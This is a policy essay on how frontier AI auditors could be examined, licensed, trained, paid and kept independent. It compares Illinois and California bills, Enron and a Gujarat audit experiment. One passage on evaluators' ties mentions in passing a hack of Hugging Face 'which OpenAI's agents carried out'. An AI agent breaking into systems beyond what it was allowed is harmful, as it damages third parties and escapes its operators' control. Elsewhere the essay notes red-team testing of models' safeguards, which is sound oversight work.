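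If every state designed its audit differently, a developer would waste the time of its own staff and of the few people able to audit it. American boiler-makers faced the same problem when each state had its own rules. Common rules would reduce this waste, and the case for them is strong on how auditors should work and how their firms should be run, because ISAE 3000 and the ISO standards already cover much of this.

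It is weaker for criteria, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify what a model must not be able to do. An international committee that works by consensus could take years to agree on a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. If AI auditing methods are too immature for California to choose between them, they are presumably too immature for an international committee too. The alliance would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems, so some of its members may be happy to wait for criteria.

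The alliance had a stronger case when it criticised how the bill treats competence. SB 813 doesn't require an applicant to have a minimum amount of experience or to show that anyone has independently validated its methods. The agency could fix much of this when it writes the criteria.

The law also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable". California could therefore adopt ISAE 3000 for the conduct of audits and focus on writing the tests and thresholds that no international standard yet provides. Other states could copy those tests and thresholds, as they copied the engineers' boiler code.

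## How could the first AI auditors be trained, examined and licensed?

Good standards won't help much if auditors can't apply them, and the Illinois act doesn't require any public body to check that they can. The first compulsory audits begin in 13 months, which is too soon to train many people from scratch but probably long enough to write a practical examination and issue temporary permits to people who already have most of the skills. If the act covers five to twelve developers, the audits will need at most a dozen lead auditors at a time, so examiners could test each candidate much more thoroughly than they could in a profession with thousands of entrants.

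### A registry is neither quick nor cheap

A registry can take a long time to set up, even though nobody has to write an examination. California has given itself almost 28 months after passing AB 1405 to open its registry. European regulators approved the first notified body under the new medical device rules in less than two years, even though they had to inspect every applicant.

The state agency that will run the registry estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which EY could easily afford but which might put a small specialist out of business. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to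 $10,000. Fees could also be lower if the agency finds a cheaper way to run the final version or the state pays part of the cost.

This money pays for a California registry that doesn't exclude anyone for incompetence. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". A supporter of the bill, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), saw its basic requirements as a "starting point". Bennett has a point, since some clients will take a registration number as a mark of quality despite the disclaimer. But a registry also collects information a regulator needs to write a good examination later, including who the auditors are, what methods they use and what people complain about.

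Voluntary certification can start sooner than licensing because a private body needs no law to offer an examination, but uncertified auditors can still do the work. New York's banks wanted certified accountants in 1896 because bad accounts cost them money. An AI developer has less reason to want a certified auditor, since it buys the audit for other people to rely on, and it might prefer an auditor who couldn't pass the examination.

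Licensing would stop unqualified people from signing audits. It would also do the most harm if the test were bad, because competent people who failed couldn't work and developers might have nobody else to hire.

| First step | Time to start | Cost | Does it keep out incompetent auditors? | Can the rules tighten later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 28 months in California | $5 million to $10 million a year, on the 2025 estimate | No | Yes, if the law lets the agency add standards |
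| Voluntary certification | Possibly months | Mostly examination fees | Only if clients insist on it | Yes for newcomers, but existing holders may object |
| Licensing | Probably a year or two, after a law passes | Examination plus enforcement | Yes, if the test is good | With difficulty, unless licences expire |

Illinois could try a compromise, amending its act to presume that anyone with a recognised certificate has "demonstrated competence" and letting others prove their competence in another way. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, suggested in 2024 that governments help to create certificates for AI auditors and that regulators formally recognise the suitable ones, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Most developers would choose a certified auditor to be safe. A skilled evaluator who hadn't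 taken the examination could still work, but the developer would have to justify the choice.

### The main existing certificate shuts out model testers

Illinois would need a certificate worth recognising. ISACA, the association that also certifies the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025. Candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. ISACA at first accepted three, including the CPA and its own certificate for IT auditors (CISA). ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* lists others, such as the qualification for chartered certified accountants. According to its brochure, ISACA also asks for experience in IT auditing or advice, and some technical experience with AI.

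The AAIA examination has 90 questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to *What is AAIA* by Training Camp, which sells preparation courses. It costs $599, or $459 for ISACA members. Nearly half of it concerns AI operations, and the syllabus in Digicomp's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)* includes planning an audit, sampling and collecting evidence. Holders renew every three years through continuing education, without retaking the examination, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. Training Camp puts the requirement at 30 hours over the three years.

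This is a reasonable course for an IT auditor who has to check a bank's chatbot, but a poor way to qualify people for frontier audits. A METR researcher who has tested models for years would first have to qualify as some kind of auditor or accountant, and CISA alone normally takes five years of relevant work, although education can replace part of that. Candidates also have an average of 100 seconds per question, which is enough to show that they know what a sample is, but not that they would notice two releases missing from a developer's list. Ten hours of study a year also seems very little when the models change every few months.

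The alternatives have similar limits. A speaker quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* pointed to certificates for people who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Groves and colleagues note that some other schemes, such as IAPP's, are better suited to people who manage AI risks inside a company than to outside auditors.

Experienced people may ignore all of these certificates. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that many people "in the trenches" don't need another certificate. If the best auditors don't get certified, a certificate could suggest that its holder is a beginner. Legal recognition in Illinois would give experts a reason to take the examination, provided that the certifier admits them.

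### Lead auditors, firms and teams need different checks

The Pentagon checks both individual auditors and the firms that employ them, because a personal qualification can't show whether the auditor's employer will protect a developer's secrets, and a good firm can still send its least experienced staff.

Regulators could also approve the team for each audit. One official could read a dozen Illinois team lists in a few days, though the Pentagon could hardly do the same for 80,000 contractors. The lead auditor would have to pass a personal examination, because that person signs the conclusion. The firm's accreditation would cover its security, quality control and complaint handling. For each audit, the official would then only have to check that the team had the right expertise, such as a biologist if the developer's framework relies on tests of biological knowledge.

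Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme whose basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability testing, alignment, information security or biosecurity. Firms would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and their quality management, and a government might require an accredited firm when it buys AI services. People without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. This rule matters a great deal while the profession is new, because it lets newcomers learn on real audits and lets a specialist such as a virologist help for two weeks without studying audit law.

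Groves and colleagues also recommend separate tracks for different specialities, and one of their interviewees wanted separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. The tracks could become too narrow, however. An endorsement in testing one kind of AI agent could become obsolete soon after it is awarded, so it would make sense for endorsements to expire sooner than the basic qualification.

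### Britain plans to start with individuals

The UK government compared three approaches in its September 2025 roadmap: qualifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow, and approval took an average of six months to a year in a cybersecurity scheme the roadmap cites. Assurance firms also combine processes differently for each client, so a client might learn little about the whole job from a certificate for one process. There were too few technical standards to support accrediting firms. The government thought auditing could be a useful first speciality for certifying individuals, because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

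The consortium carrying out the plan has five workstreams, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The code of ethics, the skills framework and the work on access to information are all due around June 2027. The consortium is also to design a registration process and make recommendations on data standards, international recognition and the profession's future. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported in September that work on the code and the framework was under way.

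Even if the consortium finishes on time, a British certificate probably won't exist when the Illinois audits begin. Illinois could borrow the skills framework, but should be cautious because the founding members include no organisation that specialises in testing frontier models. They do include the national accreditation service, the British standards body and the National Physical Laboratory. Their framework may therefore fit a hospital's diagnostic software better than an unreleased model that might help someone build a weapon.

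### Somebody unqualified has to write the first examination

Groves and colleagues found no agreement on who should certify AI auditors, and many interviewees suggested their own organisation. Most accepted that a government or national accreditation scheme should back the certificate. That doesn't settle who should write the first exam, when nobody has yet qualified. New York had the same problem with certified public accountants in 1896, and let people who weren't CPAs examine the first ones.

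An examination panel for AI auditors could include a senior financial auditor, a model tester, a security assessor, a lawyer and someone from a government institute that tests models. Together they would know most of the job, though no single member would know all of it. Developers' staff could check that the examination resembles their real work, but neither they nor companies that sell preparation courses should set the pass mark.

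The panel could also test candidates on the records of an imaginary developer, with ten faults planted in them. Two releases might be missing from the official list, staff might have tested the wrong version of a model, and an executive might have raised a danger threshold the day after a bad score. Because the panel knows where the faults are, it can mark the answers without being better at auditing than the candidates or deciding what a perfect auditor would have done.

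A longer mock audit separates strong candidates from weak ones better. If candidates must find seven out of ten faults to pass, someone with an 80% chance of finding each fault will pass about 88% of the time, while someone with a 40% chance will pass about 5% of the time. If they must find four out of five, the pass rates are about 74% and 9%.

Candidates should be allowed to use AI tools in the examination, since they will use them at work. The panel would therefore have to run the best available models on the records before the examination. If a model finds all ten faults, the examination mainly tests whether candidates can use the model. The panel should also try the mock audit on experienced auditors, experienced model testers, and clever people who are neither. If the outsiders do as well as the experts, the mock audit tests cleverness more than expertise.

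Such an examination would take time from the same small group of people who could work as auditors. If three examiners spent a week on each of 30 candidates, it would take 90 person-weeks, or about 21 person-months, which is more than two light audits would take. But Illinois needs few lead auditors, so the panel would not have to do this on the same scale every year.

### Temporary permits make a lenient start less risky

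Some auditors will have to start work before they have passed any exam. The fairest way to choose them is by their past work. An accountant might qualify by having led several assurance engagements, and a model tester by having led published evaluations of at least two frontier models. Neither has shown competence in the other's field, so they would have to work as a pair and both sign the report. Years of experience or a senior job title would be weaker evidence of competence.

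If these permits were permanent, early mistakes would last for decades. Suppose a state admits 60 people in 2028 and 15 of them are incompetent. If the permits expire after three years and everyone then takes the ten-fault mock audit, about 40 of the 45 competent auditors will pass, but only about one of the other 15. With one resit allowed, about 44 competent auditors and two incompetent ones would pass. The resit is worthwhile because losing five good auditors could leave a developer without an audit team.

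That still gives the 15 weak auditors up to three years to sign bad reports. To limit the damage, a permit might require the panel to review the working papers from a holder's first two audits before that person could lead one alone. The reviewers would need to see the evidence in full, but the Illinois act lets developers restrict what leaves their premises, so the audit contract would have to let the reviewers read it on site. A temporary permit could also cover only the simpler conclusions, such as whether staff ran the promised tests. Only people who have passed would then judge whether those tests were good enough.

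Expiry dates can also cause problems. Europe's old medical device certificates nearly all ran out at once, and the EU had to extend them. A state could avoid a rush by randomly assigning permits terms of two, three or four years. Political pressure to extend the permits is a harder problem. If there are still too few auditors in 2031, developers and permit holders will both ask for an extension, and legislators may agree rather than leave a compulsory audit with nobody to perform it. The best protection against this is to train more auditors before then.

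### Five months of study could convert an accountant or a researcher

In research for the UK government, the Alan Turing Institute found that every kind of AI auditor needs to know about risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they audit. People who audit governance also need leadership and strategic skills, and those who test systems need much deeper technical knowledge. A course for frontier auditors might look like this, with rough estimates of full-time study.

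| Subject | What a candidate should be able to do | Weeks for an accountant | Weeks for a model researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence | List releases without relying on the developer, choose a sample, judge whether a lapse is material, word a conclusion | 1 | 8 |
| Model evaluation | Rerun a test, calculate its margin of error, notice when testers made too little effort or the model suspected a test | 10 | 2 |
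| Security | Find out who can copy the model weights and whether anyone could have edited the logs | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and law | Establish who could have stopped a release, and apply the Illinois act | 2 | 4 |
| Ethics | Recognise conflicts of interest, protect secrets, resist pressure to soften a finding | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 18 | 20 |

After training, the accountant would be able to question a model tester's work but not do the tester's job. Auditors already work this way in other fields. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which the California Assembly committee quotes, doesn't expect its members to be experts on every topic and tells them to bring in technical help when they need it. The researcher, who already knows how models fail, would spend most of the extra time learning to read documents skeptically and write conclusions that the evidence supports.

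Five months is short by the standards of other professions. ICAEW's chartered accountants have traditionally needed 450 days of supervised work, usually over about three years, and the Pentagon requires its lead assessors to have at least five years in cybersecurity. But courses for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors typically last about a week. A five-month conversion is plausible only because both groups bring years of relevant experience. A graduate with neither background would probably need three or four years.

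If a panel wrote the syllabus in the first half of 2027, a first class could study from July and receive temporary permits in January 2028. Its members could each work on two or three light audits that year and earn full permits in 2029, though this schedule leaves almost no room for delay.

Someone also has to pay for the training. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, 20 weeks away from work costs about $190,000, nearly half of what a firm might charge for one light audit. Paying this before it had a client would be quite a risk for a firm, particularly as the specialist could then leave for an AI developer. Governments or donors could train 20 researchers for about $4 million.

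Universities may be the best place to recruit auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. They also acknowledge concerns about people moving between auditing and industry. A doctoral student who audits a developer may well apply for a job there within months.

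### Longer courses don't necessarily produce better auditors

Some people will want a much stricter entry requirement than five months of study. American accountancy is a useful test case. From the 1980s, states began to require 150 semester hours of university education for a CPA licence, about 30 more than an ordinary bachelor's degree, which in practice meant roughly a fifth year of study.

States adopted the rule at different times, so the accounting researcher John Barrios could compare states that had it with states that didn't yet. In a study published in 2022, he found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession and deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the rule did no better on his labour-market measures of quality than those who hadn't needed the extra year. The two groups left public accounting at similar rates,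 and their writing was about equally good.

Careers and writing are indirect measures of quality, and an accountant can be promoted for pleasing clients, so the extra year may have improved audits in ways that Barrios couldn't see. The study also isn't evidence against examinations, because candidates in every state took the same national CPA examination. Barrios measured what an extra year added for people who had to pass it anyway. The evidence therefore supports testing what auditors can do and counts against requiring a fixed time in a classroom first.

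States have begun to reach a similar conclusion about accountants, partly because they have too few of them. In January 2025, Ohio changed its law to accept a bachelor's degree, two years' experience and a pass in the exam. California followed that October with AB 1175 (CalMatters, *AB 1175*, 2025). According to GovBuddy's *AB 1175*, the law creates alternative entry requirements, phases out older provisions in January 2029, and lets the state license people who hold a comparable licence elsewhere.

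Unnecessary barriers would do even more harm in AI auditing. In a pool of 60 people, a degree requirement that deterred one in ten would remove six auditors, nearly enough for one deep audit. An entry course should therefore be optional for anyone who can pass the mock audit without it. Recognizing licenses across state borders would also help, since Illinois and California will need the same few people.

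### California gives accountants a shortcut

AB 1405 requires licensed accountants and their firms to register like other auditors. But according to the text on CalMatters, it treats them as meeting several of the law's duties if they follow the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's ethics code and attestation standards. These duties are to include the required contents in audit reports, follow the rules on independence, and give each team the necessary knowledge and skills. If the state agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

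Some of this is justified. Accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on what a report must contain, and a second set could contradict them. They also have more to lose than most AI auditors, since the board can take away a licence they need for all their other work. Illinois and California need large accounting firms, which might decide that a dozen AI audits weren't worth the effort if they had to follow two slightly different rulebooks.

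The case is much weaker for competence. The AICPA's code requires accountants to be competent for the work they accept, so an accountant can't lawfully audit a frontier developer with a team that knows nothing about AI. But the CPA examination doesn't test whether someone can tell a good biological capability test from a bad one, and the accountancy board has no obvious expertise in judging that skill after a complaint. In Europe, licensed accounting firms declined to give opinions on platforms' algorithms.

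The shortcut could also make it harder to raise competence standards later. The agency's power to adopt further standards on competence is in the same list of duties that accountants automatically satisfy. If California began requiring a mock audit in 2030, METR's staff might have to pass it while a Big Four partner could rely on a CPA licence from 1995. Legislators could fix this by removing the exemption for competence while keeping it for independence and report contents.

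## Who should choose and pay the auditor, and what protects the auditor's independence?

A well-trained auditor can still write a dishonest report to keep a client. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. This auditee-pays model is also how company audits normally work. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported far more truthfully when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. Such a system would be hard to copy for frontier AI because there are few auditors to assign and most of the obvious candidates have some tie to the developers.

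### How the client's money affects the findings

The most obvious pressure on an auditor is the hope of repeat business. A firm that earns $400,000 a year from a light audit and expects to keep the client for ten years could lose $3.6 million in later fees by writing a harsh first report. A lenient report would cost it nothing unless someone found out. A company can also shop for a lenient auditor by asking several firms how they would treat a doubtful point before hiring one, or it can replace a critical auditor afterwards, as X did in Europe. The audit firm may also hope to sell the client other services, and its staff may hope to work there one day.

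Being hired by a company can bias even an honest auditor in its favor. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe asking professional auditors to judge ambiguous cases. Some were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary. AI auditors will also have to judge many ambiguous questions, such as what a developer meant by "severe".

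Small specialist firms would depend most on each client. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm needs extra safeguards if one listed client provides more than 15% of its fees two years in a row, and after five such years it must normally give up the audit. A firm that did only frontier audits and charged the same fee for each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Only one such firm could do so if the Illinois act covers twelve developers, and none could if it covers five.

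### Enron was a small client for Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen's size did not protect its judgement of Enron, an energy company it could afford to lose as a client. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partner in charge and his office in Houston. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron. They thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, after Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen stopped him from handling Enron's questions.

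Andersen had other conflicts. It had done internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by about $586 million since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients.

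In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or acting as its management. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, now hires and pays the auditor. The partner leading an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. A firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.

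The evidence that consulting fees corrupt auditors is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, among companies in financial trouble, auditors with large non-audit fees were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. Andersen might have been lenient with Enron even without the consulting, since $25 million a year in audit fees was already a good reason to keep the client. Congress still lets companies pay their own auditors, so that incentive remains.

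### In Gujarat, the same auditors became more truthful

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a more radical change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The auditors' reports went to the state pollution regulator, but the plants chose and paid the auditors.

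The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the others with the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called a back-check
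- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were also more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones, and a licensing exam would not have achieved it.

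The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a fairly modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Back-checks alone might have made a large difference, because an auditor who expects someone to repeat a measurement has a reason to report it honestly, no matter who pays.

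### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI auditing. METR's staff and EY's partners are not obviously more honest than the engineers in Gujarat, and a frontier developer has far more money to tempt them with.

Random assignment carries over less well to Illinois. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a good supply of auditors who could do similar work at any of them. Illinois might have five developers and three capable audit firms, each with a conflict of interest at one or more developers. If only two firms are eligible to audit a given developer, drawing between them adds little randomness. But a developer that can neither choose nor dismiss its auditor loses most of its influence over the auditor, even if it can guess which firm it will get.

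Back-checks would work for the repeatable parts of an AI audit. Suppose an auditor checks 40 releases and falsely reports that 4 of them passed. If a second team repeats 8 randomly chosen checks, it has a 61% chance of finding at least one false report. If the auditor lied about only one release, the chance is 20%. Those odds would worry an auditor who stood to lose a licence. The second team couldn't repeat a judgement about whether an executive had enough authority to stop a release, but it could read the same interviews and say whether it agreed.

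Bonuses for accuracy are harder to use in AI audits, since they require a correct answer to compare with the auditor's finding. An engineer could measure the smoke from a Gujarati chimney again, but nobody can do the same for the likelihood that a model will cause a catastrophe. A bonus would have to reward accuracy on the smaller facts that a back-check can settle, and the auditor might then put too much effort into those and neglect the rest.

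The plants in Gujarat presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see the true readings and act on them. Illinois officials will see a copy the developer has redacted, so an honest audit may do less to change the developer's behavior.

### Three state laws treat conflicts differently

Illinois and California both allow the audited company to pay the auditor, but they differ much more on other conflicts of interest. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 with California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, and AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters.

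| Conflict | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Banned if the developer or the auditor has one in the other | The state agency considers whether financial relationships affect judgement | Banned if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | No specific ban, but the general independence rule applies |
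| Auditing one's own work | No rule | No specific rule | Banned if the auditor materially designed, built or ran what it would audit |
| Job negotiations | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned for individuals while they work on the audit |
| Recent employees of the audited company | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned for 12 months if they had a material role in the subject of the audit |

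SB 813, which covers only auditors that want the state's designation, also bars them from depending on the developer for their operations or management. Each year, designated organisations must report any funding changes that bear on their independence, and the agency must consider conflicts of interest when it sets the rules for suspending them. AB 1405 is stricter on most points, but it doesn't start until 2029, and licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

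Illinois's act has the biggest gaps in its independence rules. A consultant who wrote a developer's safety framework in 2027 could audit the developer's compliance with it in 2028, and a member of the developer's safety team could resign and start auditing the developer days later. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of everyone involved, so readers might learn of these ties unless the developer redacts the passage. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Its ban on such interests applies to "the third party", which is usually a firm, so an individual auditor who owned shares in the developer might only have to disclose them.

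California legislators removed an important safeguard from AB 1405, a 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with a company after auditing it. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job there as soon as their part in the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit. But a long ban on joining a client would be a heavy burden in this field. A specialist who audited four developers every year would always be barred from joining any of them, and those might be four of the best employers in the country. Legislators could limit the ban to the lead auditor and others who decide on the conclusions, and the audit firm could pay them more to accept it.

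A ban on hiring a developer's recent employees to audit it excludes fewer people than a broader ban on ties to the developer. Suppose 40 people have the skills for a deep audit of one developer. Three of them left its safety team within the past year, six left earlier, five are close to someone who works there, and eleven belong to organisations that its employees donate to. If these groups don't overlap, the 12-month rule in AB 1405 leaves 37 people, although the law's general ban on relationships that impair independence could exclude a few more. A rule against all four kinds of tie would leave 15. A deep audit takes six specialists, so 15 would be enough for this developer. But deep audits of five developers would take 30, and the developers would all be recruiting from the same 40 people.

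### Anthropic's two evaluators have opposite problems

Anthropic's embedded evaluators show that independence is difficult even when a company invites scrutiny. Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It does not pay METR for the work, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

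Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a good safeguard and adds almost no burden. The Illinois act has no equivalent, and a developer there could try to forbid such comments by contract.

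Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic, Gyges objects, could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, and no fee is involved, but it couldn't do much of its most valuable work without the access Anthropic gives it. It may therefore have a reason to avoid offending the company. Ending the arrangement would harm Anthropic somewhat because the public would notice, particularly while the company is preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion.

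Accenture, the other main evaluator, has the more traditional conflict of being paid by the company it evaluates. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet.

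An auditor's other business with a developer may threaten its independence more than the fee does. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, their colleagues would have trouble selling it. American securities rules let an auditor buy a client's products as an ordinary customer but generally forbid the two from going into business together, so Accenture could not audit Anthropic's accounts under those rules.

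Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic isn't an Illinois audit, so it doesn't break these rules. But if Anthropic wanted Accenture as its Illinois auditor, someone would have to decide whether a joint business group counts as a "financial interest".

### Donors, friends and movements

Evaluators who refuse developers' fees still need money, and it can come from developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control, and Transluce promises to disclose any paid evaluation.

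This is more candid than most organisations would be, and the donors may well want tough evaluations. But if much of their wealth is in their employer's shares, a Transluce report that damages the company could reduce what they can give next year. According to Bak-Coleman, the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, doesn't require donors to disclose such stakes. He also complains that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling the evaluator.

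Personal ties have caused more public argument. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's agents carried out, is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. That answers the question about timing, but an investigator could in principle also be influenced by a spouse's hopes of a position. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that former employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

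METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that accountants would generally have a conflict if they had dated or lived with the people they audited. That is a reasonable rule for choosing who works on a particular audit, but it doesn't follow that the whole organisation should be disqualified. An audit firm with thousands of partners can easily find one who has never met the client. METR would find that harder, but it can keep the people with the closest ties off the team.

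The complaint about some evaluators' ties to effective altruism is different, because such ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who has worried about AI catastrophes for a decade might exaggerate the danger, or might trust a company whose staff share the same worries. But a shared belief that AI is dangerous is weak evidence that a particular test result is wrong, and repeating the test would be a better check. Some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies, so METR faces suspicion of being both too alarmed about AI and too friendly with the companies building it.

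### Other ways to choose and pay

The easiest reform is probably a common fund, in which a state charges every large developer a levy and pays the auditors from it. At $3.4 million each, deep audits of twelve developers would cost about $41 million a year, plus administration. The United States already funds its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, mainly through a charge on listed companies. But a fund isn't enough if developers still choose their auditors, because lenient firms would still win more work.

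A regulator could choose the auditor instead. Illinois would have to amend its act to allow this, because the act requires the developer to retain the auditor. The state could draw up a list of qualified firms without serious conflicts of interest and let the developer strike out one, as parties to an arbitration often do with proposed arbitrators. A developer worried about one firm's security could then avoid that firm without choosing its own auditor. The regulator should also appoint the auditor for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and let the developer end the contract early only for a stated reason such as a leak.

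Politicians could influence the choice. An official could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival. Drawing names from the list at random would reduce this risk, even if the list had only two or three names. Federal assignment looks unlikely for now, since Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself.

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. The European Union makes most listed companies change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow longer. The United States requires only the lead partner to change. Congress asked the GAO to study whether the whole firm should have to change, and the GAO concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient way to protect independence. Most large audit firms told the GAO that a new auditor's first year would cost over 20% more, because the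 auditor has to learn the business. If that holds for AI, changing firms every three years would add about 7% to the average cost, which developers could easily afford.

The bigger difficulty is that rotation requires enough firms to rotate between. If three firms audited five developers and changed places every three years, each firm could see the secrets of most of the developers within about a decade. An attacker who broke into one firm could then steal secrets from most of the developers. It seems better to start by rotating the lead auditor every few years and keeping the same firm.

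Insurers could hire the auditors if they were willing to cover AI risks. But an insurer might respond to an audit that finds problems by raising the premium instead of making the developer fix them, and it has no particular reason to publish the results. Insurance audits could therefore supplement the Illinois audit, but they are a poor replacement for it.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. They have the expertise and no reason to flatter a competitor, but they could gain by exaggerating its faults and copying its methods. A developer would therefore be foolish to give a rival the access that a deep audit requires.

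### When no auditor is fully independent

Suppose Illinois banned auditors with significant financial, commercial or social ties to the developer, and Anthropic needed an auditor. METR might be disqualified because of its social ties, Transluce because of its donors, and Accenture because of its joint business with Anthropic. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluating its models, hosts models that compete with Anthropic's. Large accounting firms also have ties to AI developers. Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Claude available to about 470,000 staff, and PwC has resold OpenAI's ChatGPT since 2024. Anthropic might have to hire a firm that has no conflicts but knows very little about how frontier models work.

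EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An incompetent auditor with no conflicts of interest could be worse than a skilled one with a few, because the developer could mislead the incompetent auditor without having to pressure it.

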